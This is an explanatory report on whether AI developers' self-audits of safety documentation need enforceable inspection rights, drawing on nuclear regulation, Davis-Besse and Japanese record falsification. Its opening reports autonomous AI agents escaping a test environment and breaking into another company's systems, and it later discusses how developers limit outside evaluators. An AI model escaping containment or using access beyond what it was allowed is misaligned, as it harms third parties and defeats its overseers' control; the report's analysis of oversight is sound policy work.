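# Whether AI developers' internal audits of safety documentation need independent inspection rights

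## What is an internal audit of safety documentation, and what does an inspection right add?

Safety documentation records the hazards of an organisation's work, the tests it has run, the safeguards it relies on and its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. Nuclear operators have kept such records for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now produce them too, and write and check most of them themselves. An internal audit is one such check, in which staff who did not do the work examine it and report to the board or to senior management. An inspection right is a legally enforceable power to see records, places, people or systems whether or not the inspected party consents.

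A dispute arose in 2026 over whether AI developers' own checks need to be backed by an inspection right. In July, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) include that breach among the events that prompted calls for better independent oversight.

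### The documents and the records beneath them

At a nuclear plant, safety documentation includes the safety analysis and the inspection records. In the safety analysis, the licensee (the company that holds the operating licence and is legally responsible for safety) works through what could go wrong, such as a coolant pipe breaking, and argues that the reactor would stay within its limits. Inspection records contain measurements, such as the depth of a crack in a weld or the time a valve took to close, along with dates and signatures. The analysis depends on these records because an argument that assumes a pipe is sound is only as reliable as the measurements of that pipe.

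Frontier AI developers use other names for their safety documents. A safety framework is a published set of rules on which risks the developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. A system card, published with a model, reports the tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report is a longer argument that the risk from the company's models is at a stated level.

All of these are based on material that outsiders seldom see: logs of single trials, transcripts of what the model did, the grades that a person or a program gave each one, and the messages in which staff settled what would count. Turning that material into a percentage and a paragraph involves choices at every step, and a reviewer who starts from the finished document has to take those choices on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information rarely lets a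 reader tell the precise conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

### Four kinds of check

| Check | Who chooses the scope | Who can refuse access | Who sees the result | What follows from a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team review: the people who did the work go over it again | The team | Nobody; the team already holds the records | The team and its managers | Whatever the managers decide |
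| Internal audit: staff who did not do the work check it | The head of audit proposes, the board approves | Managers can obstruct, and the board can overrule them | The board and senior management | Discipline by the employer |
| Third-party audit: an outside body checks against stated criteria, under a contract | The company and the auditor, by negotiation | The company | The company, and the public as far as the contract allows | A contract dispute, or the auditor walks away |
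| Legal inspection: an inspector acts under an inspection right | The inspector, within the statute | Nobody, lawfully, within the statute | The regulator, and others as the law provides | A legal penalty, if the law sets one |

Team review takes few extra resources, and the reviewers know the work better than anyone who comes later will. But they also share its assumptions. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep their doubts quiet, and to pressure on safety staff to narrow a review or sign it off early so that a release stays on schedule.

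Internal audit is meant to loosen both. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) makes the board responsible for approving the audit plan and budget and for authorising the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, who runs the function. Auditors are to have unrestricted access to the data, records, staff and physical property they need. If managers restrict that access or press auditors to change a finding, the standards treat it as an impairment of independence. A company may hire an outside firm to do the work, but it remains an internal audit because the firm's client is the board.

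On paper, an internal auditor can see about as much as a government inspector, but the auditor's authority is weaker because it comes from within the company. Under the same standards, the board, senior management and the chief audit executive may agree that some of these conditions are unnecessary, so long as the executive documents the reasons and the substitutes. If they disagree, the executive documents the disagreement and makes the record available to an external quality assessor. Unless a law prescribes the audit function, nobody outside the company can make the board keep these conditions.

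A third-party audit is done by people who had no part in producing the document. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation (measuring or analysing a system's properties) from verification (confirming whether a specific claim is true). Doing either seriously requires non-public information. Developers grant access to it through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they keep substantial influence over timing, scope and publication. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post reporting the results. Goyal and colleagues report that after the Hugging Face breach, the only outside investigation was carried out by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, which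 both sides had agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

Payment is only part of this dependence. METR takes no compensation for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but the companies still provide the access and the tokens, the units they use to measure model usage.

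A contract can still give auditors extensive access. In November 2026 OpenAI said that outside assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A willing company could agree to show almost any kind of evidence. But a contract cannot bind a developer that declines to sign it, or guarantee the auditor access after it ends.

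A legal right of inspection means the company no longer decides whether to admit inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. When a commenter likened its inspectors' access to the warrantless search that the Supreme Court struck down in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the NRC replied that all licensees and permit holders had consented in advance to lawful inspections. On that view, an operator consents when it takes the licence and cannot later refuse. A company that needs no licence to train a model has given no such consent, so a legislature that wanted inspectors inside AI companies would have to create a licence or find another legal basis for access.

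### The powers that make up an inspection right

An inspection right includes eight powers worth distinguishing, and a legislature can grant some of them without the others.

- Demand documents. The inspector names a record and the company must hand it over.
- Enter premises. At US reactors, NRC inspectors get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", in the words of the regulation that FindLaw's *Inspections* reproduces. They still have to show identification and follow the rules on security and radiation.
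- Copy raw records: measurements, logs and datasets as they stood before anyone summarised them.
- Interview staff in private, with no manager in the room and no company say over who talks. Contracts can fall well short of this. OpenAI will select the employees with whom the safety lab Apollo Research may speak during its assessment, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).
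- Run tests, or order the company to run them. A US rule on the storage of spent nuclear fuel, in FindLaw's *Inspections and tests*, obliges the licensee to perform whatever tests the NRC deems appropriate or necessary, or to let the NRC perform them.
- Arrive unannounced. The reactor regulation goes further than permitting surprise: the licensee must ensure that its employees and contractors do not pass on word that an inspector has come.
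- Publish findings. The NRC checks its inspection reports for proprietary information and then releases them. An AI evaluator's contract can bar it from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.
- Penalise obstruction. If refusal, delay and false answers cost nothing, the other seven powers are closer to requests.

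Existing laws combine these in different ways. In the European Union, market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product rules, have many of them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists full access to documentation and datasets, entry to business premises, unannounced on-site inspections, the taking of product samples for reverse-engineering, and, only under certain conditions, access to source code.

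California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). This requirement is much weaker than a power to demand documents, since the company picks what goes into the summary. The same paper points out that before using any of the eight powers, a regulator has to know whom to ask for information, and that it cannot independently determine what systems a developer is running purely in-house.

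### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests whether its safeguards stop a model from answering dangerous requests. It reports 2 safeguard failures in 1,000 trials, or 0.2%, in the system card. The raw log contains 1,200 trials, but staff discarded 200 as invalid, including 20 failures. The full log therefore has 22 failures in 1,200 trials, or 1.8%, about nine times the published rate.

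Staff may have discarded the trials honestly, since a trial can be invalid because the test program crashed or the grader marked a harmless reply as a failure. If all 20 discarded failures were grading errors and the other 180 discarded trials were sound, the correct figure is 2 failures in 1,180 trials, slightly better than the one in the card. If the 20 failures were real and the 180 passes were the faulty trials, it is 22 in 1,020, or 2.2%. If the company's safety framework set the limit for release at 1%, the decision to release would depend on why staff discarded those trials.

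A reviewer who saw the log would have a strong reason to ask about the discarded trials, because they failed 10% of the time, fifty times the rate among the trials that staff kept. The reviewer would then need to establish whether staff wrote the rule for discarding trials before or after they saw the results.

Real evaluation results also depend on choices like this. METR's summary of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its measurement on a suite of software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs. The developer in the invented case left a comparable disclosure out of its summary.

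In a team review, the team needs no special power to find the discarded trials because it already has the log. But the people who would have to raise the issue are the ones who discarded the trials, and they presumably believed they were right to.

An internal auditor can find the 200 trials with the access to records that the board has authorised, if the auditor uses that access to check everything down to the test log. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the information an auditor might examine into structural, procedural, operational and technical. An internal report on the test is procedural and could be in perfect order here, while the log is technical. An auditor who reads the log will tell the board about the 200 trials, but the public figure will stay at 0.2% until someone in the company chooses to correct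 it.

A third-party auditor's access depends on the contract. With only the system card, the auditor can check that 2 failures in 1,000 trials is 0.2%, but needs the log to count the failures. A contract may also let the auditor query the model without seeing the log. If the true failure rate is 1.8%, 1,000 new trials should produce about 18 failures, compared with the 2 expected from the card. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the auditor would not know the cause, and the developer could reply that the new test was harder. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade confidence in an audit. The levels rise partly with how little the auditor has to take on the company's word.

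A legal inspector with the power to copy raw records would find the discarded trials, provided the demand covers every trial and not just the ones staff counted. The power to demand documents might yield only the card and a tidy internal report. In private interviews, the inspector could ask the engineer who discarded the trials what the rule was and when it was introduced. Arriving unannounced would make it more likely that staff had not altered the log before the inspection. With the power to run tests, the inspector would expose the same gap the third-party auditor saw, without needing the developer's agreement. Publication would show the corrected figure to the people who had read the wrong one. The penalty matters earlier, when someone has to tell the inspector whether there were any other trials.

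None of these powers helps an inspector who does not think to compare the number of trials in the log with the number in the card.

### What would make enforceable access necessary

The dispute is over which of these checks is enough. Internal audit is enough only if auditors see the raw evidence, boards act on what auditors tell them, and outsiders have some reason to believe that both happen. Voluntary outside review depends less on trust in boards, but it is enough only if every developer whose models pose serious risks agrees to take part and keeps granting access when the results are embarrassing.

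Enforceable access is necessary if those conditions fail, especially if refusals and bad results tend to come from the same companies at the same times. However, Goyal and colleagues note that companies resist opening their models to auditors because of concerns about trade secrets and privacy. Internal auditors may also record less in their notes if they expect an outsider to read them. An inspection right is therefore justified only if it reveals problems that internal audit and voluntary review would both have missed, and if those problems are serious enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

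## How do nuclear regulators check a plant operator's own checks?

American nuclear plants have had three kinds of check at the same time for more than four decades. The licensee audits its own work, an industry body runs voluntary reviews by staff from other plants, and the NRC inspects under legal powers. The plants' history therefore helps to show what inspectors find that the other two checks miss. The NRC has also had to decide, in 2018–2019 and again in 2026, how much of its own inspection it could do without.

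### The licensee's own audits

Every US licensee must run a quality-assurance programme that meets the eighteen criteria in Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations. Criterion XVIII requires the licensee to audit all aspects of the programme on a planned schedule, using written procedures or checklists. The auditors must be trained and have no direct responsibility for the area they examine. The managers of that area review the results, and auditors return to areas where they found deficiencies. Criterion I adds that quality-assurance staff must be independent enough of cost and schedule pressures to raise problems. Unlike the Institute of Internal Auditors' conditions, these criteria are federal regulations, so a licensee's board cannot waive them.

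These rules may change, because in July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing that also covers quality assurance, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC's chairman hoped to send the commissioners a final version around the turn of the year.

Unlike periodic audits, the corrective-action programme runs every day. Criterion XVI requires the licensee to identify and correct faults promptly and, when a fault is significant, to find its cause and stop it recurring. In practice, anyone at the plant can write up a problem in a condition report. Staff grade its significance, assign someone to fix it and record how they closed it. A plant generates thousands of these reports a year, so faults that staff grade as minor get little investigation.

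### Peer review by INPO

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is independent of any one licensee but not of the industry. The operating companies founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and all of them belong to it. An INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant about every two years. The team combines INPO staff with operators and engineers on loan from other companies. Team members watch people at work, interview them, read condition reports and compare what they see with INPO's own standards, which go beyond the legal minimum. INPO then gives managers a list of areas to improve and grades the plant overall from 1 to 5.

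INPO cannot issue fines, but it has influence because chief executives hear one another's grades in closed meetings and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. NRC staff can read the evaluation reports, but INPO does not publish them, reasoning that people speak more freely in confidence. Outsiders therefore cannot check how often a peer team caught something that the licensee had missed.

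The NRC does not treat INPO's assessments as a substitute for inspection. In a 2026 vote on inspection hours, NRC Commissioner Crowell described them as complementary to the agency's independent oversight and "not as a replacement" for it (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*).

### What the NRC's inspectors do

The licensee must give NRC inspectors immediate access to the reactor site and rent-free office space there. At least two resident inspectors work from that office at each operating plant. They walk through the plant, watch tests and read condition reports. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices come for inspections that need more expertise or more people, such as engineering, radiation protection and security inspections.

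Under a separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.9, everything a licensee tells the NRC must be complete and accurate in all material respects, and so must the records that the regulations require it to keep at the plant. A licensee can therefore break the law by keeping a false maintenance record, even if no inspector has ever asked to see it. A licensee that learns of something with significant implications for public safety must notify the NRC within two working days.

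Inspectors cannot repeat all of the licensee's work, so they sample it and examine how well the licensee finds and fixes its own problems. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) describes the four parts of this second task until 2026: routine reviews of the corrective-action programme, a review of trends every six months, a yearly follow-up of selected problems and a team visit every two years. Over ten years these produced 972 findings, more than any other inspection procedure.

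The NRC grades each finding by colour. Green means very low safety significance, and white, yellow and red are progressively worse. The grades feed into the Action Matrix, a table in which plants with worse results move from Column 1 towards Column 5 and receive more inspection. Of the 972 findings, 12 were white, and none of those came from the team visits.

### Davis-Besse

All these layers were in place at Davis-Besse, a reactor on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, when workers discovered in March 2002 that acid had eaten a cavity about six inches deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the coolant at that spot.

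The coolant in this type of reactor contains boric acid. For years, coolant had seeped through a cracked nozzle in the lid, dried into a crust and corroded the steel underneath. The licensee's own records contained signs of this. During the refuelling shutdown of 2000, staff photographed rust-red deposits on the lid and attached the picture to a condition report. Crews also repeatedly changed filters inside the containment building because rust and boric acid kept clogging them. But other paperwork from the same shutdown recorded that staff had cleaned the lid and found no damage, although much of the deposit remained.

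In August 2001 the NRC asked operators of similar plants about cracked nozzles, and wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. The licensee, FirstEnergy, overstated in its answers how thoroughly it had examined the lid, and argued for waiting until its next planned shutdown. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant but accepted a mid-February shutdown instead.

Resident inspectors were entitled to read the condition reports, so lack of access does not explain why the NRC missed the damage. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that inspectors knew of signs of leakage and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or fully report them. It added that the NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer and so inspected less and asked fewer questions. The NRC's own task force judged in 2002 that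 the damage could have been prevented. It said that the NRC, FirstEnergy and the industry had all failed to follow up on what other plants had learned about boric acid, and that the NRC had not put together information it already held. The NRC's inspector general found that the decision to let the plant run into February was a further cause, and that staff had made it largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

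The duty to be accurate led to penalties only afterwards. The NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million in 2005, and in 2006 FirstEnergy paid $28 million under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency. By then, the false record of the cleaning had probably done much of its harm. An inspector who relied on that record had no reason to ask to see the lid, but would have had a very good reason after comparing it with the photograph.

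### The proposal to credit self-assessments

In 2004 NRC staff examined who had found the more serious engineering and fire-protection problems at US plants. Of the 17 findings graded worse than green over three years, the NRC had identified 11. In seven of those 11 cases, the licensee's staff already knew about the problem but had not seen how serious it was. The numbers are small, but they suggest that inspectors recognised the seriousness of known problems at least as often as they discovered new ones. Inspectors can also misjudge how serious a problem is, as they did at Davis-Besse.

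In *Proposed Transformational Changes to Nuclear Regulatory Commission Engineering Inspections*, Isom (2018) forwarded a report on behalf of an NRC working group. The group was reviewing the inspections that look for latent faults, which are design errors that stay hidden in normal running and routine tests and might appear only in an accident. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's main lobby, wanted licensees to do some of this work themselves. Plants in the two best columns of the NRC's Action Matrix would carry out a self-assessment every three years, using a template the NRC had endorsed. The NRC would choose the sample and send an inspector to observe. In return, it would drop its team inspections of design, fire protection and the systems that carry away the reactor's heat.

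NEI pointed to eighteen years of improving performance and argued that inspectors were running out of important components whose original design they had not checked. It also argued that licensees would spend less on supporting inspections and learn more about their own plants. Cost was a large part of the case, and critics thought it was nearly all of it. Lyman (2019), who works on nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, noted in *Aging nuclear plants, industry cost-cutting, and reduced safety oversight* that cheap natural gas had put many plants under financial strain and that reactor owners pay fees to cover NRC inspections. Lyman also described a 2018 letter from Greg Halnon, who chaired a group representing licensees. Halnon complained that findings rated white or worse caused public-relations trouble and misled financial analysts about risk, and he asked the NRC to give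 credit for self-assessments in place of one of its inspections.

The working group did not accept NEI's plan, but it did not reject the idea either. Its members quickly agreed that the NRC needed to carry out an independent engineering inspection at every site every year. They also looked at a similar NRC pilot from the 1990s, in which a licensee with a good record could assess itself while the NRC did a reduced inspection. The agency had expected the reduced inspection to take about a quarter of the usual effort, but a review in 2000 of 23 of these self-assessments found smaller savings. The working group also found no demonstrable gain in safety, only a general sense that licensees took more ownership of problems they had found themselves.

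The group still saw some promise in the idea. Engineers who did the assessments might come to know their plant's design better, and licensees might examine the systems that worried them, whereas many existing self-assessments covered whatever the NRC was due to inspect next. The group therefore suggested a much smaller exchange than NEI's. In each four-year cycle, the NRC would do one comprehensive engineering inspection and two narrower ones, and the licensee could take over a third narrow one. Only licensees with consistently strong performance would qualify. NRC inspectors would review the licensee's work and do their own inspection if it fell short, and the conclusions would be public. The exchange would start only after the industry had written a standard and the NRC had tried it out.

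Most public comments were hostile. The owner of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts had decided to close it by June 2019 because it was losing money, and people living nearby did not believe the owner would look for or report anything expensive to fix. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that plant staff would let their own assumptions shape what they chose to examine. It also objected to reserving self-assessment for top performers, because plants with good reputations had received less attention before 2000 and some had turned out to be in worse condition than the NRC thought. Davis-Besse, too, had a good reputation and turned out to be in worse condition than the NRC thought.

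Commissioner Jeff Baran made the most direct case against the change, in remarks published by Nuclear Plant Journal (2019). He said that licensees already assess their own readiness before major NRC inspections, yet inspectors "still identify issues that the self-assessments did not". This is close to a natural test, because both groups examine the same plant within a short time and the licensee has good reason to find problems first. The evidence would be stronger with a count of the problems the self-assessments had caught. Baran also cited more than 2,000 findings from engineering inspections since 2000, most of them green. He answered the objection that green findings hardly matter by saying that some would have become more serious if the NRC had not caught them early.

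The House also objected, passing a spending bill in June 2019 with report language against the changes. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *House Democrats Push Back Against Proposed Changes* (2019) reports that on 15 July four Democratic committee and subcommittee leaders wrote to the NRC's chairman that it would be a mistake to make nuclear power more competitive by weakening safety oversight. NRC staff had already left self-assessment out of their recommendations, dated 28 June. On 7 August the agency confirmed in *Reactor Oversight Process Enhancement Initiative* (2019) that it was no longer considering the idea, but gave no reason. Lyman wondered whether the recent crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had played a part.

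Two years later the staff withdrew the rest of the package, and *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2021) recorded the commissioners' approval. A revised version of the working group's engineering inspections began in 2023, with the NRC doing all of them.

### The 2026 cuts

The pressure returned in 2024, when the ADVANCE Act required the NRC to identify improvements to its oversight. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens. In February 2026 NRC staff proposed cutting routine inspection at a typical site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. In *Trump has undermined the agency*, Nilsen reported for CNN that an internal document put the cut at 40%. King's paper divides the hours as follows.

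| Inspection area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety, including engineering | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Performance data, problem-solving by the licensee, and events | 327 | 165 |

Resident inspectors stay, with at least two at each plant, and take over some of the work of the regional specialists.

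*Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) sets out two important changes the commissioners made when they approved the plan on 25 March. First, they kept the regular team inspection of licensees' corrective-action programmes, which staff had wanted to abolish, but narrowed its scope and reduced it from four inspectors every two years to two inspectors every three years. Second, they cut engineering inspections further than staff had asked. Staff had proposed one 175-hour inspection a year, but the commissioners decided on one every three years, or about 58 hours a year, compared with 280 under the old programme.

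The new programme cuts NRC engineering inspections more than the plan the working group considered in 2018. That plan had three NRC engineering inspections in four years and a licensee self-assessment that the NRC would review. The new programme has one NRC team inspection in three years. Nobody proposed formal self-assessments this time, and licensees need not put anything else in place of the missing inspections. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports the chairman, Ho Nieh, as observing that inspectors could still sample engineering work under other procedures. In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026), Marzano wrote that the changes together meant "greater reliance on licensees to identify and correct deficiencies", but voted for the package on the understanding that engineering inspections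 would remain annual.

The public will also see less of what inspectors find. Under the new screening rules, inspectors will generally document a fault as a finding only if it had some actual impact, such as putting safety equipment out of service. A loss of safety margin that leaves the equipment working counts as minor. The licensee must still correct it, but Crowell noted that an unknown share of the problems that used to appear in inspection reports will now appear only in the licensee's corrective-action programme. That makes the programme's reliability more important, which was one of Crowell's reasons for keeping the team inspection. Weaver was generally more willing to make cuts but also wanted to keep the team inspection (*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*).

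Security is where the NRC has come closest to the industry's old proposal. Federal law requires mock attacks on nuclear plants at least every three years, to test whether the guards can stop them. The NRC has been running these exercises, but after the current cycle licensees will run them while the NRC observes and inspects. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that NRC-led drills will end by 2028. Morgan Lewis describes a smaller change from earlier in the year: a white finding that the licensee identifies itself no longer counts against the plant in the Action Matrix, though the NRC still follows it up.

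### The evidence for inspecting less

The NRC defends the changes by arguing that plants have become safer while inspection hours have barely changed. King's paper reports that events with the potential to lead to reactor damage have fallen by about 60% since 2000. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at roughly half the rate of the programme's first five years, and findings worse than green have averaged about 70% fewer a year since 2015 than before. The agency also argues in *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that some areas took up a lot of inspection time but produced very few findings or safety benefits. Nieh said in an NRC statement (2026) that the changes "right-size our oversight program".

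These are real improvements, and an agency should sometimes be able to inspect less as an industry gets better. But they happened while the NRC was inspecting at the old level or above it. Crowell pointed out that inspection hours had peaked near 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012, so part of the gain may come from the inspections that the NRC is now cutting. The figures are also a poor guide to latent design faults. In 2018 the working group examined performance statistics that the industry had proposed as possible replacements for engineering inspections, and concluded that none gave direct insight into such faults. On the low yield of findings, Marzano argued that engineering inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, so most of what they find will seem minor at the time.

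The staff concede much of this in their own list of drawbacks. Without large teams and deep reviews of plant design, they write, inspectors may miss some latent problems and take longer to notice early signs of declining performance. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had made significant safety findings that the plants had missed. The same employee did not expect the cuts to lead to another major accident, given the industry's strong focus on safety. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, was more worried and cited the "self-inspections" that overlooked problems at Fukushima before the 2011 disaster.

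An NRC spokesperson told Nilsen that the agency can adjust inspection hours again based on safety performance. To do so, the agency must notice a decline in time. Emergency shutdowns will still be visible, but findings will fall simply because inspectors spend fewer hours looking and document fewer of the faults they see. In September 2026 Representative Marcy Kaptur, one of the leaders who signed the 2019 letter, and Senator Patty Murray asked Nieh what level of performance would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed. Their letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, requested an answer within 15 days.

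The NRC plans to assess the whole programme by December 2028 and to review the new engineering inspection 24 months after it starts. If the agency spreads those inspections evenly over three years, about a third of sites will not have had one when the review begins.

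## How did falsified safety records pass internal checks at Japanese nuclear operators?

At Davis-Besse, NRC inspectors could have found a photograph in the plant's own files that contradicted the false cleaning record. Staff at two Japanese operators withheld such evidence from the government. At Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), they left cracks in reactor parts out of inspection reports in the 1980s and 1990s. At Chubu Electric, they told the regulator they had picked simulated earthquakes by a neutral rule, when they had searched large numbers of them for ones that suited the plant. Both companies checked their own paperwork, and both answered to a regulator with legal powers of inspection.

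### TEPCO's hidden cracks

Until 2003, Japan's industry ministry inspected a set list of equipment whenever a reactor shut down for its periodic inspection. Operators examined many other parts in "self-imposed inspections", which the law did not require. These parts included the core shroud, a steel cylinder that surrounds the fuel and guides cooling water through it. TEPCO hired contractors, especially General Electric (GE), to do much of this work.

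TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified (16 cases)* describes how staff at three plants handled inspection results. In many cases the English-language report mentioned signs of cracks and the Japanese version did not. In others TEPCO told the ministry about a crack but gave a later date for its discovery, so that its report seemed prompt. At Fukushima Daiichi in 1993, TEPCO had four clamps fitted to a cracked pipe that sprays emergency cooling water and had them painted black so that nobody would notice them. When GE proposed in 1997 to mention signs of cracks at another plant, Fukushima Daini, TEPCO declined.

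Contractors had little reason to insist on accurate records. According to Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, a senior official at Hitachi agreed to delete mention of cracks from a 1992 report because TEPCO was a client. By TEPCO's own account, as described in the magazine, its maintenance staff cared most about finishing inspections and restarting on schedule, and they came to believe that they need not report a problem that had no bearing on safety. Japan had no rule at the time for how much cracking was acceptable in a part still in use, so reporting even a harmless crack could mean a long shutdown.

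In July 2000 an inspector who had worked on TEPCO's reactors for GE wrote to the ministry about the steam dryer at Fukushima Daiichi 1, which removes water droplets from the steam. TEPCO had found cracks in the dryer in 1989, reported only the serious ones and ordered GE staff to revise the inspection report. The ministry asked TEPCO to investigate the allegation and gave the company the inspector's name.

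The ministry did not disclose the affair until 29 August 2002. Some of Modern Power Systems' sources said officials could not confirm the first allegation because TEPCO had destroyed the inspection records and repaired the equipment. The officials stayed in touch with the inspector, who pointed them to another case, but they reportedly did not contact GE until November 2001. GE still had copies of records that TEPCO had destroyed a year after the inspections. With GE's information, TEPCO identified 29 suspect cases. It judged its own conduct inappropriate in 16 of them and said that none raised a safety issue.

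TEPCO kept misreporting while the ministry investigated. It confirmed cracks in the shroud at Fukushima Daini 3 in May 2001 but told the ministry that it had found them on 6 July. That October, in a shroud inspection report the ministry had requested, it left out signs of cracks it had already found at three other reactors.

### Deceiving the inspectors

The ministry's inspectors visited Fukushima Daiichi 2 in 1998, after an anonymous tip about cracks in its shroud. TEPCO acknowledges that it deleted references to the cracks from the report before the inspectors came, and asked for the same deletions in the English version so that the two would match. It also hid the cracks themselves with a metal plate at the base of the stand that held the old shroud.

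Staff falsified statutory tests as well. The containment vessel around a reactor has to be nearly airtight, and engineers test it by filling it with pressurised gas and measuring how fast the pressure drops. In 1991 and 1992, staff at Fukushima Daiichi 1 secretly fed in compressed air during the test to make up for leaks. The government learned of this in autumn 2002 and ordered the reactor to stay shut for a year.

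More cases came out after the ministry ordered power companies in 2006 to search their records for past misconduct. TEPCO reported in January 2007 that staff had falsified data in statutory inspections 199 times between 1977 and 2002. In 1992, for example, a pump at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 1 broke down shortly before an inspection, and staff rigged the control-room signals so that the pump appeared to start.

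These inspectors had the right to be there, but TEPCO knew when they were coming and what they would look at. An unannounced visit in 1998 would have left TEPCO less time to position the metal plate, and a demand for GE's original files would have made positioning the plate pointless.

Japan amended its nuclear laws in December 2002. From October 2003, the law required operators to carry out the inspections that had been voluntary and to keep records of the results. The government also introduced rules for judging whether a cracked part could stay in service, raised penalties and created a new body to review how operators ran their inspections. These changes gave staff less reason to hide harmless cracks and made it harder to lawfully destroy records of them.

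Chubu Electric also admitted in 2002 that it had left eight cracks at its Hamaoka 3 reactor out of its reports to the government. Its later misconduct affected the same reactor, but this time staff manipulated a calculation, and the new rules on equipment inspections did little to prevent that.

### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquakes

Hamaoka, Chubu Electric's only nuclear plant, stands on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Its reactors have been shut since 2011. To restart units 3 and 4, the company had to satisfy the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which Japan created after the Fukushima disaster, that the reactors would withstand the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the site might experience.

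Chubu Electric described its method in an interim report to the government, *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026). Nobody can predict exactly how a fault will rupture, so engineers simulate the same earthquake 20 times with different random numbers. They average the 20 resulting waves and use the wave closest to the average as the representative wave. The comparison covers shaking at many frequencies and in three directions. The company submitted 225 representative waves for different faults and assumptions.

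A simplified example with invented numbers shows how to defeat this rule. Suppose five simulated waves peak at 600, 700, 800, 900 and 1,000. The average is 800, so the rule selects the wave that peaks at 800. An engineer who wants 650 can first pick a wave that peaks at 650, then look for four others that peak at 550, 600, 700 and 750. These five average 650, so the rule now selects the engineer's wave. A reviewer who checks the file will find five genuine simulations, a correct average and the right wave marked as closest to it.

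Staff at Chubu Electric did this in 2018 and 2019, but they had been choosing among whole sets of waves since 2012 at the latest. They generated many sets of 20 waves, perhaps 100 sets, applied the rule properly within each and submitted the set they preferred. In the invented example, another five waves might peak at 560, 650, 740, 820 and 930. The rule then gives 740 without tampering within the set, and the engineer only has to leave out the set that gave 800. The average of 20 waves does not vary much by chance, which limits how far this practice can lower the figure.

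The limit began to matter in May 2018. The NRA told the company to include an earthquake on the nearby A-17 fault and to assume that faults near the site could rupture at depths shallower than 8 kilometres. The company settled on 5 kilometres. Staff then found no set with a suitable representative wave. They put all the waves, 2,000 in the company's example, into a spreadsheet and extracted those that stayed within a design limit the company had already derived by another method. They picked one of these and replaced the other waves in its set until it was the closest to the average. For some combined earthquakes, they also checked their choice with the engineers designing the equipment and buildings that had to withstand it.

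*Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (Kamisawa, 2026), an article for the anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, gives the peak of that design limit as 1,200 gal (a unit of acceleration) horizontally. Kamisawa guesses that staff wanted to avoid greatly exceeding it, and the spreadsheet procedure fits that guess well. In March 2026 the company had still not established how strong the shaking would have been under its declared method.

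A reviewer would need records of the waves left out of the file to expose the engineer in the invented example. The simulation program's log would list far more than five runs. Instructions to the contractor who ran the simulations would include requests for replacements, and the contractor's invoice might include charges for them. A reviewer without any of these records could rerun the simulation with new random numbers, and the results would cluster around 800.

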